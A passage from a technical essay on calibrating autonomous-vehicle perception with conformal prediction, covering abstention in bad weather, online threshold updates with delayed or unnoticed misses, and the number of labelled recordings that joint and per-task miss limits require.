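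The decision to abstain may itself become less reliable in bad conditions. *Beyond Confidence* (Kumar, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) combined prediction sets with an abstention threshold and tested them on image and lidar classification with simulated rain, fog, snow and blur. The system abstained more often as conditions worsened, as it should, from 13.5% of cases under mild disturbance to 63.4% under severe. But the paper reports lidar coverage only as above 84.5%, for sets meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. The task was to classify single objects, so the test included no undetected pedestrians.

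### Adjusting thresholds on the road

Online methods drop the assumption of exchangeability and correct the threshold as errors come in. After each frame, the vehicle would update its threshold by

$$\tau_{t+1} = \tau_t - \eta\,(L_t - \alpha),$$

where $L_t$ is the loss of frame $t$, $\alpha$ the budget and $\eta$ a step size. A loss above the budget lowers the threshold, and a loss below it raises the threshold. Adding up the updates over $T$ frames gives

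$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t - \alpha = \frac{\tau_1 - \tau_{T+1}}{\eta T}.$$

If the threshold stays within a fixed range, the right side shrinks towards zero, so the average loss approaches the budget however the weather changes. *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (2026) reviews several methods of this type, most of which refine the step size. The rule can also adjust one position on a joint path, using the any-miss loss as $L_t$.

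The rule needs $L_t$, however, and a vehicle doesn't know that it has missed an object when the miss happens. It could learn of some misses later, for example when a pedestrian first detected at 20 metres must already have been visible at 40. Suppose it notices half of its failures this way and counts the other frames as successes. The rule then keeps the rate of noticed failures at 6%, so the true any-miss rate is 12%. An object that no sensor ever detects doesn't affect the threshold.

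Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, extend the rule to feedback that arrives late or gets lost. If feedback arrives at most $d$ frames late and none is lost, the average loss differs from the budget by at most $1/(\eta T) + (d+1)/T$ for scores between 0 and 1. Suppose a car drives for an hour a day, recording 10 frames a second, and people label the recordings within a week. The delay is then up to 252,000 frames, and the second term alone stays above 1 percentage point until the car has driven for about 700 hours, long after the fog that caused the misses has cleared.

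Wang and Simeone handle missing feedback by giving more weight to the losses that do arrive. This works because their method chooses at random which cases to follow up, so the probability that feedback is missing is known for each case. When a car fails to notice a miss, the feedback is missing because the object was hard to see, and nobody knows the probability of that. Wang and Simeone tested their method on tumour images, question answering, image classification and radio links, where the true answer eventually becomes available.

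Even with perfect feedback, a long-run average is a poor limit for a vehicle. With a step size of 0.01 and a 6% budget, 100 seconds of driving without a failure raise the threshold by 0.6, because the rule moves the average loss up towards the budget. A car would then enter a town from an empty motorway with a very strict threshold. A developer can prevent this by capping the threshold at the value calibrated beforehand. The long-run average loss still cannot exceed the budget, provided that the detector misses nothing at the most permissive threshold. A detector that never proposes some objects fails this condition, and the rule may then push the threshold to its lowest value and leave it there.

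*Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) makes larger corrections after more harmful errors, which would suit driving better. But its controller also has to observe each error, and can correct for it only after the harm has occurred.

Slower adjustment seems more realistic. A manufacturer can collect recordings from its fleet, have people label them, and recalibrate every few months. Each recalibration is another chance to pick a threshold that is too strict by luck. Hultberg and colleagues give a correction that keeps all the successive thresholds within the limit simultaneously, with 95% confidence. With 1,000 independent frames and a 6% limit, their formula allows an average calibration loss of 3.3%, compared with 4.7% for a single calibration. With 10,000 frames, it allows 5.1% instead of 5.6%. The correction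 assumes that all the frames come from one distribution, or that the manufacturer knows the weights that relate the old frames to the new conditions.

### How many recordings several tasks need

With several tasks, the number of recordings needed depends on both the number of conditions and the number of limits the developer sets. Suppose three tasks have a total budget of 6%. The developer can calibrate the any-miss rate to 6% or each task's miss rate to 2%. The table shows the fewest independent recordings needed per condition, assuming the system misses nothing in any of them.

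| Guarantee | Joint limit of 6% | Three task limits of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| On average over calibration sets | 16 | 49 |
| 95% confidence in each limit | 49 | 149 |
| 95% confidence in all limits across eight conditions | 83 | 306 |

For eight conditions, the last row totals 664 recordings with a joint limit and 2,448 with separate limits. The joint limit needs fewer because it allows a miss rate three times as high. If the safety case allowed each task a 6% miss rate, a single task would need no more recordings than the joint limit does.

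The joint test still needs fewer recordings when the system makes some errors. Suppose each task fails in 1% of frames, independently of the others, and the developer tests one frame per recording at 95% confidence. For a 90% chance of passing, a joint test at 6% needs about 450 recordings per condition, while a test of one task at 2% needs about 1,300.

Two requirements can cancel this saving. First, a safety case will probably include a strict limit for pedestrians anyway, and a 1% limit at 95% confidence takes at least 299 recordings per condition, however the developer treats the other tasks. Second, those recordings have to contain pedestrians, unless the limit covers all frames, including those without pedestrians.

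The tasks may also depend on different conditions. Pedestrians are hard to see in the dark, traffic lights against a low sun, and lane lines on wet or worn roads. Suppose each task is sensitive to two yes-or-no conditions of its own. Calibrating the tasks separately means covering four combinations for each, or 12 in total, which takes 1,788 recordings at 149 per combination. The any-miss rate depends on all six conditions at once, so the joint limit has to cover 64 combinations. At 49 recordings per combination, it needs 3,136, more than the separate limits do, and people have to label every one for all three tasks.

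Overlapping groups reduce that number sharply. The six conditions and their absences form 12 groups, and each recording belongs to six of them. If every condition is present in half of the recordings, 98 recordings put 49 in each group. The developer then has a limit for wet roads and another for low sun, but none for the two combined, when glare may hide both the lane lines and the traffic lights.

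Rare conditions take the longest to record. If fog occurs on 1% of trips, a fleet that records ordinary driving needs about 4,900 trips to collect 49 foggy ones, and nearly 30,000 to collect 299. Sending cars out whenever fog is forecast is faster, and Patel and Jung note that it supplies the units a test for that condition requires. The recordings still have to come from different days and places, because 49 drives through the same valley on one foggy morning could provide little more evidence than a single drive.
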